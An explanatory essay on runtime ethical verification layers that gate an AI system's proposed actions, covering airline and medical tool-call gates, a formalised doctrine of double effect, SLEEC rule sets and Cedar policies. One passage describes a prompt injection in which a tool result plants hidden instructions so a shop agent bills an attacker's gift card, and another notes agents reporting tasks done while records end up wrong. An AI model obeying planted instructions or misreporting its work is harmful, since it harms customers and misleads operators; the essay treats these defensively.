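# Checking an AI system's actions against ethical rules at runtime

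## What an ethical verification layer is

An ethical verification layer is a program that checks each action an existing AI system proposes against an explicit ethical rule before the action takes effect, and blocks the actions that break the rule. It can be added without changing the AI system itself.

An airline's customer-service agent might, for example, be a language model with access to the airline's reservation software. A customer wants to cancel a trip, and the agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool with the booking number filled in. The airline's rules forbid this cancellation because of the fare, but the tool does not contain that rule. It only confirms that the booking exists and sets its status to cancelled. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put a short piece of ordinary code in front of the tool. The code looks up the booking and checks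 the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the route. If the booking does not qualify, the code rejects the call and the tool never runs. The language model receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's result, and it can try something else, such as explaining the fare conditions to the customer.

Without the check, probably nobody would notice the mistake, because the tool raises no error and the model may well report that the task is done. Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, on a set of simulated airline tasks. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool raised an error.

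The same machinery can check a rule about refunds, which is hardly an ethical rule, and a rule about harm. The two checks differ in the information they need. A refund check can look up the fare class in a database, but no database records whether an agent intends a harm or uses it to bring about something else. Much of the difficulty of ethical checking comes from this missing information.

### The parts and their names

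The host system is the existing AI system, which in the example is the language model with its tools. The checker is a separate component that tests a proposed action or plan against a rule. A checker alone can only return verdicts, so it needs one connection to read information from the host and another to stop the host's actions. The checker and these connections make up the verification layer. A gate is a check placed directly before execution, so that no action runs without passing it.

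The rule is a norm, which specifies what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and under what conditions. For example, "Do not cancel a reservation unless its fare, timing or insurance makes it eligible" is a norm with a condition. Norms that come from the manual of a company or a trade are domain rules. Much of the technical literature uses the word "policy" for these, which can be confusing because in machine learning a policy is the function by which a learned agent chooses its next action.

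Reddy and colleagues write a gate as a function of the proposed call and the present state of the database:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

Many norms also depend on what happened earlier. One of the four gates in the airline experiment blocks any change to a record that the agent has not read in the current session. The checker cannot verify this from the booking record alone, so it needs the trace, the recorded sequence of the host's observations, actions and results. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checker around such a trace. Its rules can require that an event occurred at least once before, that a property held at the previous relevant event, or that a condition has held continuously since some event. A rule of this kind could require an agent to look up a flight's details before cancelling it.

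The verdict can also take more forms than a plain yes or no. *Agentao* (2026) describes a software environment that runs tool-using agents and maps every call they propose to allow, prompt or deny. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) counts any monitor as a guardrail if it inspects a proposed action and then blocks, rewrites or escalates it before it executes.

### Two modes

The idea of a detachable ethical check, in the form discussed here, comes from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Double effect is an old principle that allows an action that does both good and harm only if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means to the good, and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord translated the principle into a formal logic in which a theorem prover can test an action, and they named two ways of using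 it.

In the first mode, engineers build an agent from scratch to comply with the principle. In the second, they apply a double-effect layer to an existing AI system, much as a programmer runs a software verifier on someone else's code. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say the existing system can have any architecture, such as a planner, a deep neural network, a Bayesian network, a knowledge-representation system or a mixture, "as long as the system exposes a few parameters in its model".

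Under that proviso, a layer that checks for double effect must at least be able to find out what the host intends and what it is forbidden to do. A system that turns sensor data into actions with nothing readable in between does not qualify, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call verifying such a system impossible. So "any architecture" means that the host can work in any way internally, but it leaves open how many real hosts reveal enough. What the layer needs to know also depends on the norm. The airline gate needs nothing from inside the language model, since it can decide from the proposed call and the booking record.

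The first mode also has more evidence behind it than the second. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their logic on two trolley problems, standard puzzles in which saving several people means that one person dies. The prover distinguished the case where the death is a side effect from the case where it is a means. In those runs, the situation, including the agent's obligations, was already expressed in logic. For the second mode, they briefly sketched how the layer might fit a planner and a model of decisions under uncertainty, and they described this part as preliminary work to show feasibility.

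### Three kinds of host

A planner is a program that searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions leading from a start state to one where the goal holds. In the classic design, known as STRIPS, a state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action is possible, and lists of the facts it adds to the state and the facts it deletes from it. For a household robot, the action "carry the cup to the table" might require the fact "robot holds cup", add "cup on table" and delete "robot holds cup". Such plans are easy for an ethical checker to work with because the goal and every intermediate effect are written out before the system acts.

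A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial. At each step it is in a state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. Pac-Man has become a small test bed for norms on such agents. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a miniature version in which eating a frightened ghost earns an extra 200 points, so training pushes the agent towards eating ghosts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) includes a test case, "Vegan Pac-Man", that adds a norm against eating any ghost. The host here is the agent, which learned to play over 250 games. The norm is the ban on eating ghosts, and the checker is a separate logical reasoner that then supervised the agent through 1,000 more games.

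Pac-Man can see the whole maze, but a robot usually cannot see all of its surroundings, so engineers model its situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent receives only observations, such as a camera image, and each observation may fit several states of the world, so the agent has to act on probabilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out two features of these models that make ethical checking difficult: the only goal is to maximise reward, and a state in a standard POMDP is a single undivided item. A planner's state, by contrast, contains facts that a checker can sort into good and bad effects.

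The third kind of host is a language model that calls tools. Some of the text the model produces is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) trace the common design to ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls. Operators usually put the domain rules in the model's instructions and rely on the model to apply them. The model can fail to do so by mistake, as in the airline case, or because someone has planted instructions in the material it reads. Sankar and colleagues illustrate the second danger with a shop's agent that is exchanging an item for a customer. A tool returns text containing a hidden instruction, and the agent proposes to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift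 card. Their checker denies the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the account.

A tool call is easy to intercept because the surrounding program has to execute it anyway and its arguments are machine-readable. The model's reason for making the call is harder to check. The model can state a reason, but a checker that accepts it relies on the word of the model it is supposed to check. This is why Sankar and colleagues don't accept any claim by the model as evidence that a customer has approved something.

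### Ethical by design, or by reasoning

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher Moor, places four kinds of agent on a scale. The first kind is a machine whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The second is an implicit ethical agent, whose designers built ethical considerations into it. A cash machine, for example, hands out the right amount of money without considering the ethics of theft, and some aircraft devices warn pilots of approaching ground. The third is an explicit ethical agent, which applies general principles to varied situations and can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor says such an agent acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". The fourth is a full ethical agent, which has consciousness and free will, and adult humans are the standard case.

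Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, adopt this scheme and give a practical reason for wanting the explicit kind. Designers now deploy systems in environments too changeable for them to work out the right action for every situation beforehand, so the system has to make some ethical decisions at runtime. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its software ranks harm to people as the gravest wrong, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft, and damage to other property. It compares the available landing sites by the number and gravity of the violations each would involve, and it chooses an empty road only if there is no empty field. Since such a system cannot choose its own criteria of right and wrong, Dennis and Fisher hold its developer or deployer responsible for making sure it reasons soundly.

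The distinction between implicit and explicit ethics is separate from the choice between building ethics in and attaching a layer. An agent built from scratch on the logic of double effect would reason explicitly about right and wrong. The airline gate is an attached layer, yet by Moor's standard it closely resembles the cash machine's daily withdrawal limit. A checker for double effect comes nearer to explicit ethics, since it weighs goods and harms and examines intentions, though the host whose actions it tests may do none of this.

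### From robot governors to tool calls

The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", an early model, used explicit rules to constrain what a military robot could do. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, cite it as an example of the most common symbolic approach to machine ethics, which limits a system's choices with rules from an ethical theory. Arkin told Robohub that his group had also developed an "intervening" governor for health care. Alan Winfield's group then built a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates every action open to the robot and scores the results: 0 if a person stays safe, 4 for a collision, 10 if the person falls into a hole. The robot may therefore bump into someone on purpose to keep them out of the hole. That first version tightly integrated the ethical scoring with the robot's ordinary choice of actions. Dennis,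 Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, set out to separate the scoring into a distinct component whose correctness they could verify.

Work on learned agents adopted this separation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presented a "shield" that keeps a learning agent within a safety specification. The shield needs the agent's inputs and outputs and an approximate model of the environment, but not access to the learning algorithm's inner workings. The supervisors for Pac-Man replaced safety specifications with norms about duties and prohibitions. Systems for language-model agents moved the checks to the tool call. Some use a second language model as the checker; Yu and colleagues name GuardAgent and ShieldAgent as examples. Their own system uses fixed rules, not a model, to reach each verdict, as do the airline gates and the checker of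 Sankar and colleagues.

This last stage draws at least as much on computer security as on robot ethics. Yu and colleagues connect it to the old security principles that a system should check every access and that the mechanism that protects it should be small enough to verify. Accordingly, most of the norms now concern payments, bookings and permissions, and the doctrine of double effect hardly appears.

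### The order of decisions

An engineer building such a layer has to start with the norm. It must be precise enough for a machine to decide whether an action complies, and somebody has to be responsible for it. Charisi and colleagues note that a machine's motive for behaving ethically comes from outside it, from designers, users and regulators, and each of these groups needs its own assurance. The norm then determines what information the checker needs, which the engineer can compare with what the host exposes. If the host does not expose enough, either the norm has to be simplified or the host has to change.

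It makes sense to choose the point of attachment only after that: a whole plan before its first step, each move of a learned agent, or each tool call. The builder then decides what follows a refusal, since a language model can read a reason and try again, while a moving robot may need some safe action at once. The builder also has to decide what happens when the checker itself fails, and builders disagree about this. Reddy and colleagues let the proposed call go through when a gate crashes, so that faulty checks do not block legitimate work, while Sankar and colleagues deny any call whose evaluation ends in an error. An assessor of a finished layer can go through the same decisions in the same order, and will want to know which of these two choices the builder made before believing any statement about what the layer prevents. The choice between using a layer, building the norm into a new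 system, and auditing the traces afterwards is best made last, because a host system that does not expose the information the norm requires may rule out a layer.

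## Writing the ethical rule in a form a machine can check

Most ethical norms leave gaps that a person fills in without noticing. "Do not harm anyone without good reason" does not specify what counts as harm, how good the reason has to be, or whether the agent's intention matters. A machine cannot check the norm until somebody has settled these questions. Philosophers have tried to settle them with general principles such as double effect. A panel of experts can settle them for one kind of robot in one kind of place, and a company's manual may already contain the answers in ordinary prose. These sources produce very different rules, which fail in different ways.

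### Double effect as four conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord start from five conditions in prose. Three are the familiar ones about intention, means and the balance of good and harm. The other two require that the action is not forbidden and that, if there are bad effects, the agent would prefer not to be in the situation at all. This last condition is counterfactual because it concerns what the agent would choose if things were different. They think it captures something important about double effect, but they left it out of the formal version because counterfactual reasoning is computationally hard. The remaining four became conditions F1 to F4.

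Their logic builds on the event calculus, which describes what happens over time. A fluent is a fact that can change, such as "P3 is dead", and Holds(f, t) means that fluent f is true at time t. An action α starts the fluents in the set α_I and ends those in the set α_T. The logic adds operators for mental states and duties. I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t, and O(a, t, σ, φ) means that a ought to see to φ in situation σ.

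The special operators are needed because ordinary logic handles mental states badly. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, the prover can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The operators block this replacement.

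Three more ingredients are numerical. The utility function μ(f, t) gives each fluent a value at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. The threshold γ is the amount by which the good must outweigh the bad. The horizon H is the last moment that counts. Γ stands for all the background formulas, ⊢ for "proves" and ⊬ for "does not prove". The printed conditions are, in slightly simplified notation:

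- F1, the action is not forbidden: Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))
- F2, the net utility exceeds the threshold: Γ ⊢ Σ(y = t+1 to H) [ Σ(f ∈ α_I) μ(f, y) − Σ(f ∈ α_T) μ(f, y) ] > γ
- F3a, the agent intends at least one good effect: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) ∨ I(a, t, ¬Holds(b, y)), for some good fluent g that the action starts or some bad fluent b that it ends
- F3b, the agent intends no bad effect: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad fluent b that the action starts, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(g, y)) for every good fluent g that it ends
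- F4, no bad effect is a means to a good one: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t1), Holds(g, t2)) for every bad fluent b and good fluent g up to the horizon, with three parallel versions for fluents that do not hold

F3a also includes a requirement, stated in words, that F2 must still hold without any of the other good effects. An agent therefore cannot justify a harm with a benefit it did not intend.

The formula for F1 seems to contain an extra negation sign. An action is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it, which is O(…, ¬happens(…)), so "not forbidden" should be Γ ⊬ O(…, ¬happens(…)). As printed, the condition holds whenever the prover cannot show that the action is allowed. A consistent Γ that forbids the action would therefore satisfy the formula, although the verbal version of F1 excludes forbidden actions.

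Even with the sign corrected, F1 and F3b are satisfied when the prover finds no proof. If the engineer forgets to write down a prohibition, or the host conceals an intention, the prover finds nothing and the action gets through. F2, F3a and F4 require a proof before the action can pass, so missing information can count against the action.

### When one effect is a means to another

F4 uses an operator, ▷, that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had to define themselves. Their idea is to delete everything involved in the bad effect from the description of the world and see whether the good effect still occurs. The bad effect was only a side effect if the good effect still occurs, and a means if it doesn't.

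The definition needs two auxiliary symbols. ⊙(f) is the set of objects named in fluent f. ⊗(Γ, θ) is the set of formulas in Γ that mention none of the objects in θ, or in other words the world without those objects. The printed definition then makes f a means to a later g if, given that both hold,

Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t2)

This appears to subtract the wrong set. ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) is already the world without the objects in f. Subtracting it from Γ leaves only the formulas that do mention those objects, and throws away the rest of the world. According to the prose, f is a means if the truth of g changes "when we remove formulae that contain entities involved in f". That corresponds to the simpler condition

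⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t2)

The reported results also fit the simpler condition. To test whether a man's death saves two others, the prover has to keep the formulas about the trolley and the tracks and remove those that name the man. Under the printed version, it would keep only the formulas that name him.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and give a case where it is counterintuitive. One effect is "hitting window w with bat b" and the other is "window w breaks". When the prover removes the bat and the window, the window does not break, but only because there is no longer a window. They say the definition still works here, and it does return the right answer, since the blow did break the window.

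Other cases with a shared object could turn out worse. For example, a drug might cure a patient but also cause a day of nausea. The nausea is clearly a side effect. But to test it, the prover removes every formula that mentions the patient, which also removes the cure, so it classifies the nausea as a means to the cure. F4 would then reject the treatment. In medicine, the same person often receives both the good and the bad effects, so this is a serious limitation for a checker in a hospital.

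### The two trolley runs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two scenarios. In both, a trolley runs along track 1, one position per moment, towards two people who cannot get out of the way, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switching scenario, the agent can divert the trolley from position 3 on track 1 to the start of track 2, where it will kill P3, who stands at position 3 on that track. In the pushing scenario, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3. The collision kills P3 and stops the trolley.

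Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Γ also contains an obligation to save P1 and P2. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote this obligation in instead of having the agent derive it, and compare it to the experiments in which researchers explicitly ask human subjects to save the two. By an inference rule, an agent that knows its situation, has an obligation in that situation and believes it has that obligation also intends to fulfil it. The prover can therefore derive that the agent intends P1 and P2 to live.

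Switching met all four conditions. Pushing met F1, F2 and both parts of F3 but failed F4. If the prover removes P3 from the switching scenario, the trolley still turns onto track 2 and the two people live, so P3's death is a side effect. If it removes P3 from the pushing scenario, nothing stops the trolley.

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
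| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Test of F4 | 0.49 s (holds) | 0.055 s (fails) |

F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios together, so a verdict on one action took about two seconds in a world with three people, one trolley and two tracks.

F2 as printed cannot produce these verdicts by itself. It adds up the values of only those fluents that the action starts or ends. Switching starts one fluent that has a value, the death of P3, so the sum is negative. Switching does not end the deaths of P1 and P2, because those deaths never begin. Counting them requires comparing the run with the action to the run without it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both runs and say that the simulation helps to compute F2, but they do not print the sums or the value of H.

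The following calculation is therefore a reconstruction. If each death counts as −1, doing nothing has a utility of −2 and either action has a utility of −1. The net utility of acting is −1 − (−2) = 1, which is above 0.5.

But F2 sums over moments, so a death should count again at every moment up to the horizon. If a person is dead from the moment the trolley arrives, then without any action P1 is dead from moment 4 and P2 from moment 5. After switching, P3 is dead from moment 6, and after pushing, from moment 3. For any horizon H of 6 or more, the net utility is H − 2 for switching and H − 5 for pushing. With H = 6, these are 4 and 1, so both actions pass F2. With H = 5, pushing has a net utility of 0 and also fails F2. The reported scenarios differ only in F4, so if deaths were counted this way, the horizon must have been at least 6.

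Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, because a longer horizon includes more moments at which a bad intention or a harmful means could be found. It need not be true of F2, since in the reconstruction a longer horizon allows the push to pass F2.

F3a needs the same repair as F2. The agent intends the good effect that P1 and P2 do not die, and no action starts or ends that fluent either.

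The push also passes F3b, which many philosophers would find odd because somebody who throws a man in front of a trolley to stop it arguably intends what happens to him. Here the agent's intentions come only from its stated obligation, which doesn't mention P3, so only F4 distinguishes the two cases. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect permits harm as a means so long as the agent does not intend it. A checker that applied her doctrine and derived intentions in this way would apparently permit the push.

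### Rules from a panel of experts

Unlike double effect, which is one rule for every situation, the SLEEC method produces a set of small rules for one machine in one setting. Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC, short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", in 2022. A group of ethicists, philosophers, lawyers and domain experts chooses the principles that matter in the setting, such as privacy or autonomy, and matches them with the machine's capabilities. Where a capability affects a principle, the group writes a default rule. It then looks for situations in which the default would be wrong and adds an "unless" clause for each, repeating the process until nobody finds a new concern or conflict. The resulting rules are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but give way when a stronger consideration applies.

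*A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a firefighting drone as its example. When the operator starts the camera, the drone must sound an alarm. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees. The first exception protects bystanders from a loudspeaker at close range. The second treats heat as a sign of a nearby fire and cancels the duty to fly home.

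To make this executable, they translate the clauses into nested conditions. With c0 as the trigger, c1 and c2 as the two exceptions and o0 to o2 as the corresponding duties, the code is in essence:

- if c0 and not c1, then o0
- if c0 and c1 and not c2, then o1
- if c0 and c1 and c2, then o2

A later "unless" therefore counts only if all the earlier ones hold too. If it is 40 degrees and nobody is nearby, the drone sounds the alarm, because the temperature clause is an exception to the exception. This is probably what everybody meant in the drone's case.

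In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. One rule applies when a patient is not exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, each overriding the instruction before it. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to go on. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

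In the code, the last clause does not override the earlier ones, although most people would read it that way. A patient who has done every repetition and is now in pain does not meet the first exception, so the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues say they chose this order so that the robot doesn't interrupt a session just because a patient lacks motivation, and that the robot's ordinary programming, not these rules, should handle severe physical problems. That division may be reasonable, but a nurse who approved the rule from its English wording could easily miss that the order matters.

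Writing the rules also meant giving vague words exact values. In the robot's model, a room is "too warm" at 26 degrees or above. A separate condition states that the robot must never have a duty to open the door and a duty to close it at the same time. The tools check for such conflicts before the rules go into use.

Earlier research on SLEEC rules mostly covered writing them and checking their consistency. De Sanctis and colleagues built a system that also runs them. A monitor translates sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules, a simulator evaluates the rules, and another component passes the resulting duties to the robot. They tested the system on 750 random combinations of conditions, and in every case the duties it issued matched those that should follow from the rules. The whole cycle added 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds.

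They also tested 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but sets of about 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds. The largest published set they compared against has 39 rules, so speed is unlikely to be a problem. They demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype cannot yet handle time conditions such as "after one minute".

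The 750 matches show that the code carries out the rules, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. To check the rules themselves, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, all computing researchers who had published on SLEEC. No patients, nurses or lawyers took part, so the group fell well short of the panel the method describes. In the interviews, one expert added a rule for patients who complain of being tired, and another reworked the rule about privacy and the door. The experts also disagreed about why the robot should refuse to share a patient's data without consent. Two saw the refusal as respect for autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, and the final version follows the third. The robot does the same thing either way, but the stated reason would matter to anyone who later wanted to weaken or extend the rule.

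### Translating instructions that already exist

Convening experts takes time, and many operators of language-model agents already have pages of instructions. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to translate such instructions into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, and a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule.

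A language model drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written domain rules. A conventional program then checks the draft for wrong syntax, references to tools or fields that don't exist, rules that can never apply, and rules that contradict each other. It returns any errors to the first model for correction, up to three times. The only check on meaning is a second language model's judgment of whether the draft matches the original text.

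Mondl and colleagues tested the result on recorded runs of agents that work with simulated medical records. The domain rules came from an earlier project by Hong and colleagues, who had hand-coded 23 of them. The text gives the total as 88 rules, while the comments in the printed Cedar files refer to 56 items. By a count, the printed rules draw on 17 of the numbered items. The comparison also includes Cedar rules that a model transcribed from the earlier project's code, because nobody could have derived them from the written text. It is therefore hard to say how much more of the text the automatic translation covers than the hand-coded version.

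Cedar blocked nearly every run in which an agent tried to write to a patient's record. On ordinary tasks it blocked 89 of 89, 79 of 84 and 85 of 86 such runs under three set-ups, and on tasks designed to provoke violations it blocked all 99. Mondl and colleagues present this as broad coverage. Many of the blocks may have been justified, because the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, and many of the recorded agents had probably done neither. But the ordinary tasks were legitimate requests, and a rule against all writing would have blocked every one of these runs. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many of the blocked actions should have been allowed.

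The printed files contain several examples of faulty translation. In one, the original text forbids the agent to mark an order as urgent unless the user has said it is urgent. According to a comment in the files, an earlier Cedar rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had authorised them. That rule could still pass the formal check, because it could have valid syntax, refer only to existing fields and contradict nothing.

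The current version still has trouble with the same field. One rule forbids the agent to mark an order "stat", the medical term for immediate, unless the user asked for urgency. Another rule, transcribed from the earlier project's code, forbids any priority other than "stat". Labeling a routine order as routine therefore breaks the second rule, and labeling it "stat" breaks the first. The rules do not strictly contradict each other, but the agent can satisfy both only by leaving the label out. The second rule denied 280 calls in the test.

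Mistakes that wrongly allow an action are harder to notice. For example, before an agent prescribes a drug, the user must confirm that the patient's allergies have been reviewed. The Cedar rule checks this by reading a yes-or-no flag, which is set by code outside Cedar. That code searches the user's earlier messages for a pattern that the files describe as "allergy/checked/reviewed/verified/none/nkda" ("nkda" is short for "no known drug allergies"). If these are alternatives, as the slashes suggest, a user who writes "checked" about something else meets the requirement. Cedar's analysis can't detect this mistake because it is in the code that sets the flag.

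The translators left out every rule that would require a judgement about the agent's words, including the rules against helping to re-identify patients and against disclosing health information for purposes other than care. Those are among the more plainly ethical rules in the document. The Cedar set begins with a rule that permits every action, so whatever the translation omits is allowed. The translators did include "Retrieve only what's needed", which they translated as a ban on requests for more than 50 entries at a time.

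Users will eventually complain about an overly strict rule because it makes the agent refuse legitimate work, but a lax or missing rule produces no complaint or error message. For each sentence of the original, the obvious test is to write one action it should allow and one it should block, then run both. Each Cedar rule has a label recording which sentence it came from, which makes this fairly easy and also makes it possible to list the sentences that have no rule. The test cases need to come from somebody other than the model that wrote the rules, because that model might repeat its own misreading.

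### What speaks for each form

Double effect is attractive because it can judge a case nobody thought of and give a reason for its verdict, since the failed condition is known. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add that it fits what people think, citing a study by Hauser and colleagues in which a large number of participants made choices that agreed with the doctrine, whatever their background and ethical persuasion. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people judged a robot's choice differently from a human's. This weakens the argument somewhat, because people may want different things from a machine than from each other. The doctrine also takes a lot of work to apply, because somebody has to supply a causal model of the situation, the agent's intentions and a value for every outcome.

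SLEEC rules need none of this. Their conditions are things a robot can sense or ask about, a nurse can read them and object, and the operator can replace them while the robot is running. But they give no guidance outside the listed situations, and De Sanctis and colleagues themselves list an incomplete set of rules as one way a system can come to behave unacceptably.

Translated instructions have the advantage that the organisation has already agreed to the text. The Cedar rules are also short enough for a security engineer to read. They work best when the norm concerns the content of a tool call, and much less well when it concerns what the agent says or why it acts.

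The forms also differ in how they handle broken rules. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* distinguishes exceptions from duties that arise when another duty is violated. In its example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed. The seaside location is an exception that cancels the ban, so the fence's colour no longer matters. Away from the sea, the owner of a white fence meets the duty to make it white but still violates the ban.

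Double effect, as formalised, tests a proposed action but has no provision for making amends afterwards. Cedar can refuse a call but can't order a remedy. SLEEC rules can, to a limited extent, because a duty may have a deadline and a fallback. For example, the care robot must gently wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes or else alert a nurse. This is a considerable advantage for a care robot, since some of its duties will fail through nobody's fault. It matters less for a booking agent, and if a norm can be written as a condition on one tool call, the builder has little reason to use a theorem prover. Double effect is worth the trouble mainly when every available action does some harm and the host can reveal its intentions.

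## What the host system must expose

A checker for double effect cannot reach a verdict by looking at the action alone. Condition F3 concerns the host's intentions, and a steering command looks the same whatever the intention behind it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore set a minimum for any host, which they call the gray-box requirement. At any time t, the checker must be able to assert two kinds of statement about a system a, if they are true:

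- Intentions: I(a, t, φ) or ¬I(a, t, φ). The checker must be able to learn both what the system intends and what it does not intend.
- Prohibitions: ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ). As printed, this formula means that φ is not forbidden, but the purpose is clear enough. The checker must know which actions are off limits.

Prohibitions are easier to supply than intentions, because the operator can write them down and give them to the checker without reading anything from the host. Intentions must come from the host itself. The words "at any time" also matter, because the checker can't use an explanation that arrives after the action to decide whether to allow it.

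The two items are a minimum, because F2 and F4 also need the outcome values and the causal model. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat these as separate inputs and assume that somebody has already supplied the utility function. Their phrase "a few parameters" therefore understates what the layer needs.

Hosts range from black boxes to white boxes. A black box reveals only its inputs and actions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to verify. With a white box, the checker can find out at any moment what the system intends, believes and knows, so they consider verification possible, "in theory at least". They did not guess where future systems would fall on this range. Today's language-model agents have features of both. Their tool calls and written reasoning are easy to read, and their developers can inspect every number inside the network, but the network has no place where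 anyone can look up an intention.

### Two cars and a dog

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use two driving systems to show why a checker needs access to intentions. Each has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. The first is an ordinary car. The second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The doctrine of double effect permits the first car's action but not the second's, because the second car intends the bad effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord stipulate that both cars have the same utility function and the same available actions. A checker that saw only the utility function, the available actions and the final choice would therefore have to return the same verdict for both cars.

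Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that an intention depends on at least the utility of an outcome and the perceived probability of achieving it. Most people would highly value winning a million dollars, for example, but they don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. This is their reply to the common objection that intentions follow from utilities. According to that objection, a dead dog has positive utility for a car that likes killing dogs, so the two cars have different utility functions.

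This reply defeats the claim that utilities alone are enough. It doesn't defeat a version of the objection that includes beliefs, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, worked out in detail. They assume an agent that maximises expected utility, with a probability for each way the world might work. Roughly, the agent does action a in order to affect a set of outcomes O if, once O is guaranteed, it has no reason left to prefer a. In simplified notation, with EU for expected utility and a′ for an alternative action:

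EU(a) ≤ max over a′ of EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

O must also be the smallest set for which this is true, so that irrelevant side effects don't count as intended.

The definition can distinguish between the two cars. As an illustration, the human's death could count −10 for both cars, while the dog's death counts −1 for the ordinary car and +1 for the cruel one.

| | Ordinary car | Cruel car |
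|---|---|---|
| Steer towards the dog | −1 | 1 |
| Steer towards the human | −10 | −10 |
| Steer towards the human, who survives anyway | 0 | 0 |
| Steer towards the human, and the dog dies anyway | −11 | −9 |
| Steer towards the human, who survives, and the dog dies anyway | −1 | 1 |

If the human is sure to survive, the ordinary car no longer has a reason to steer towards the dog, since 0 is better than −1. It therefore intends only the human's survival. The cruel car would still steer towards the dog, because 1 is better than 0. It loses that reason only when both the human's survival and the dog's death are guaranteed, so it intends both.

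So the objection is right in principle if "utility" means the car's own preferences. The utility function in F2 is an outside measure of how good or bad each outcome is, and the two cars can share that. But the calculation also shows that the checker would need to know the host's preferences over every combination of outcomes and the host's beliefs about what its actions cause. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) points out that the definition requires a utility function over all outcomes and an agent that actually maximises it. A host that exposed all this would be close to a white box. An engineer could more easily meet a requirement that the system state its goal explicitly.

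The trolley simulation doesn't help with this problem. Its intentions came from an obligation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had written in, so it never tested whether a checker can read an intention from a host. The same shortcut would fail on the cruel car. If an engineer gave the car a duty to save the human, the prover would derive an intention to save the human and nothing about the dog, so the car would pass F3b.

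### Inferring intentions from behaviour

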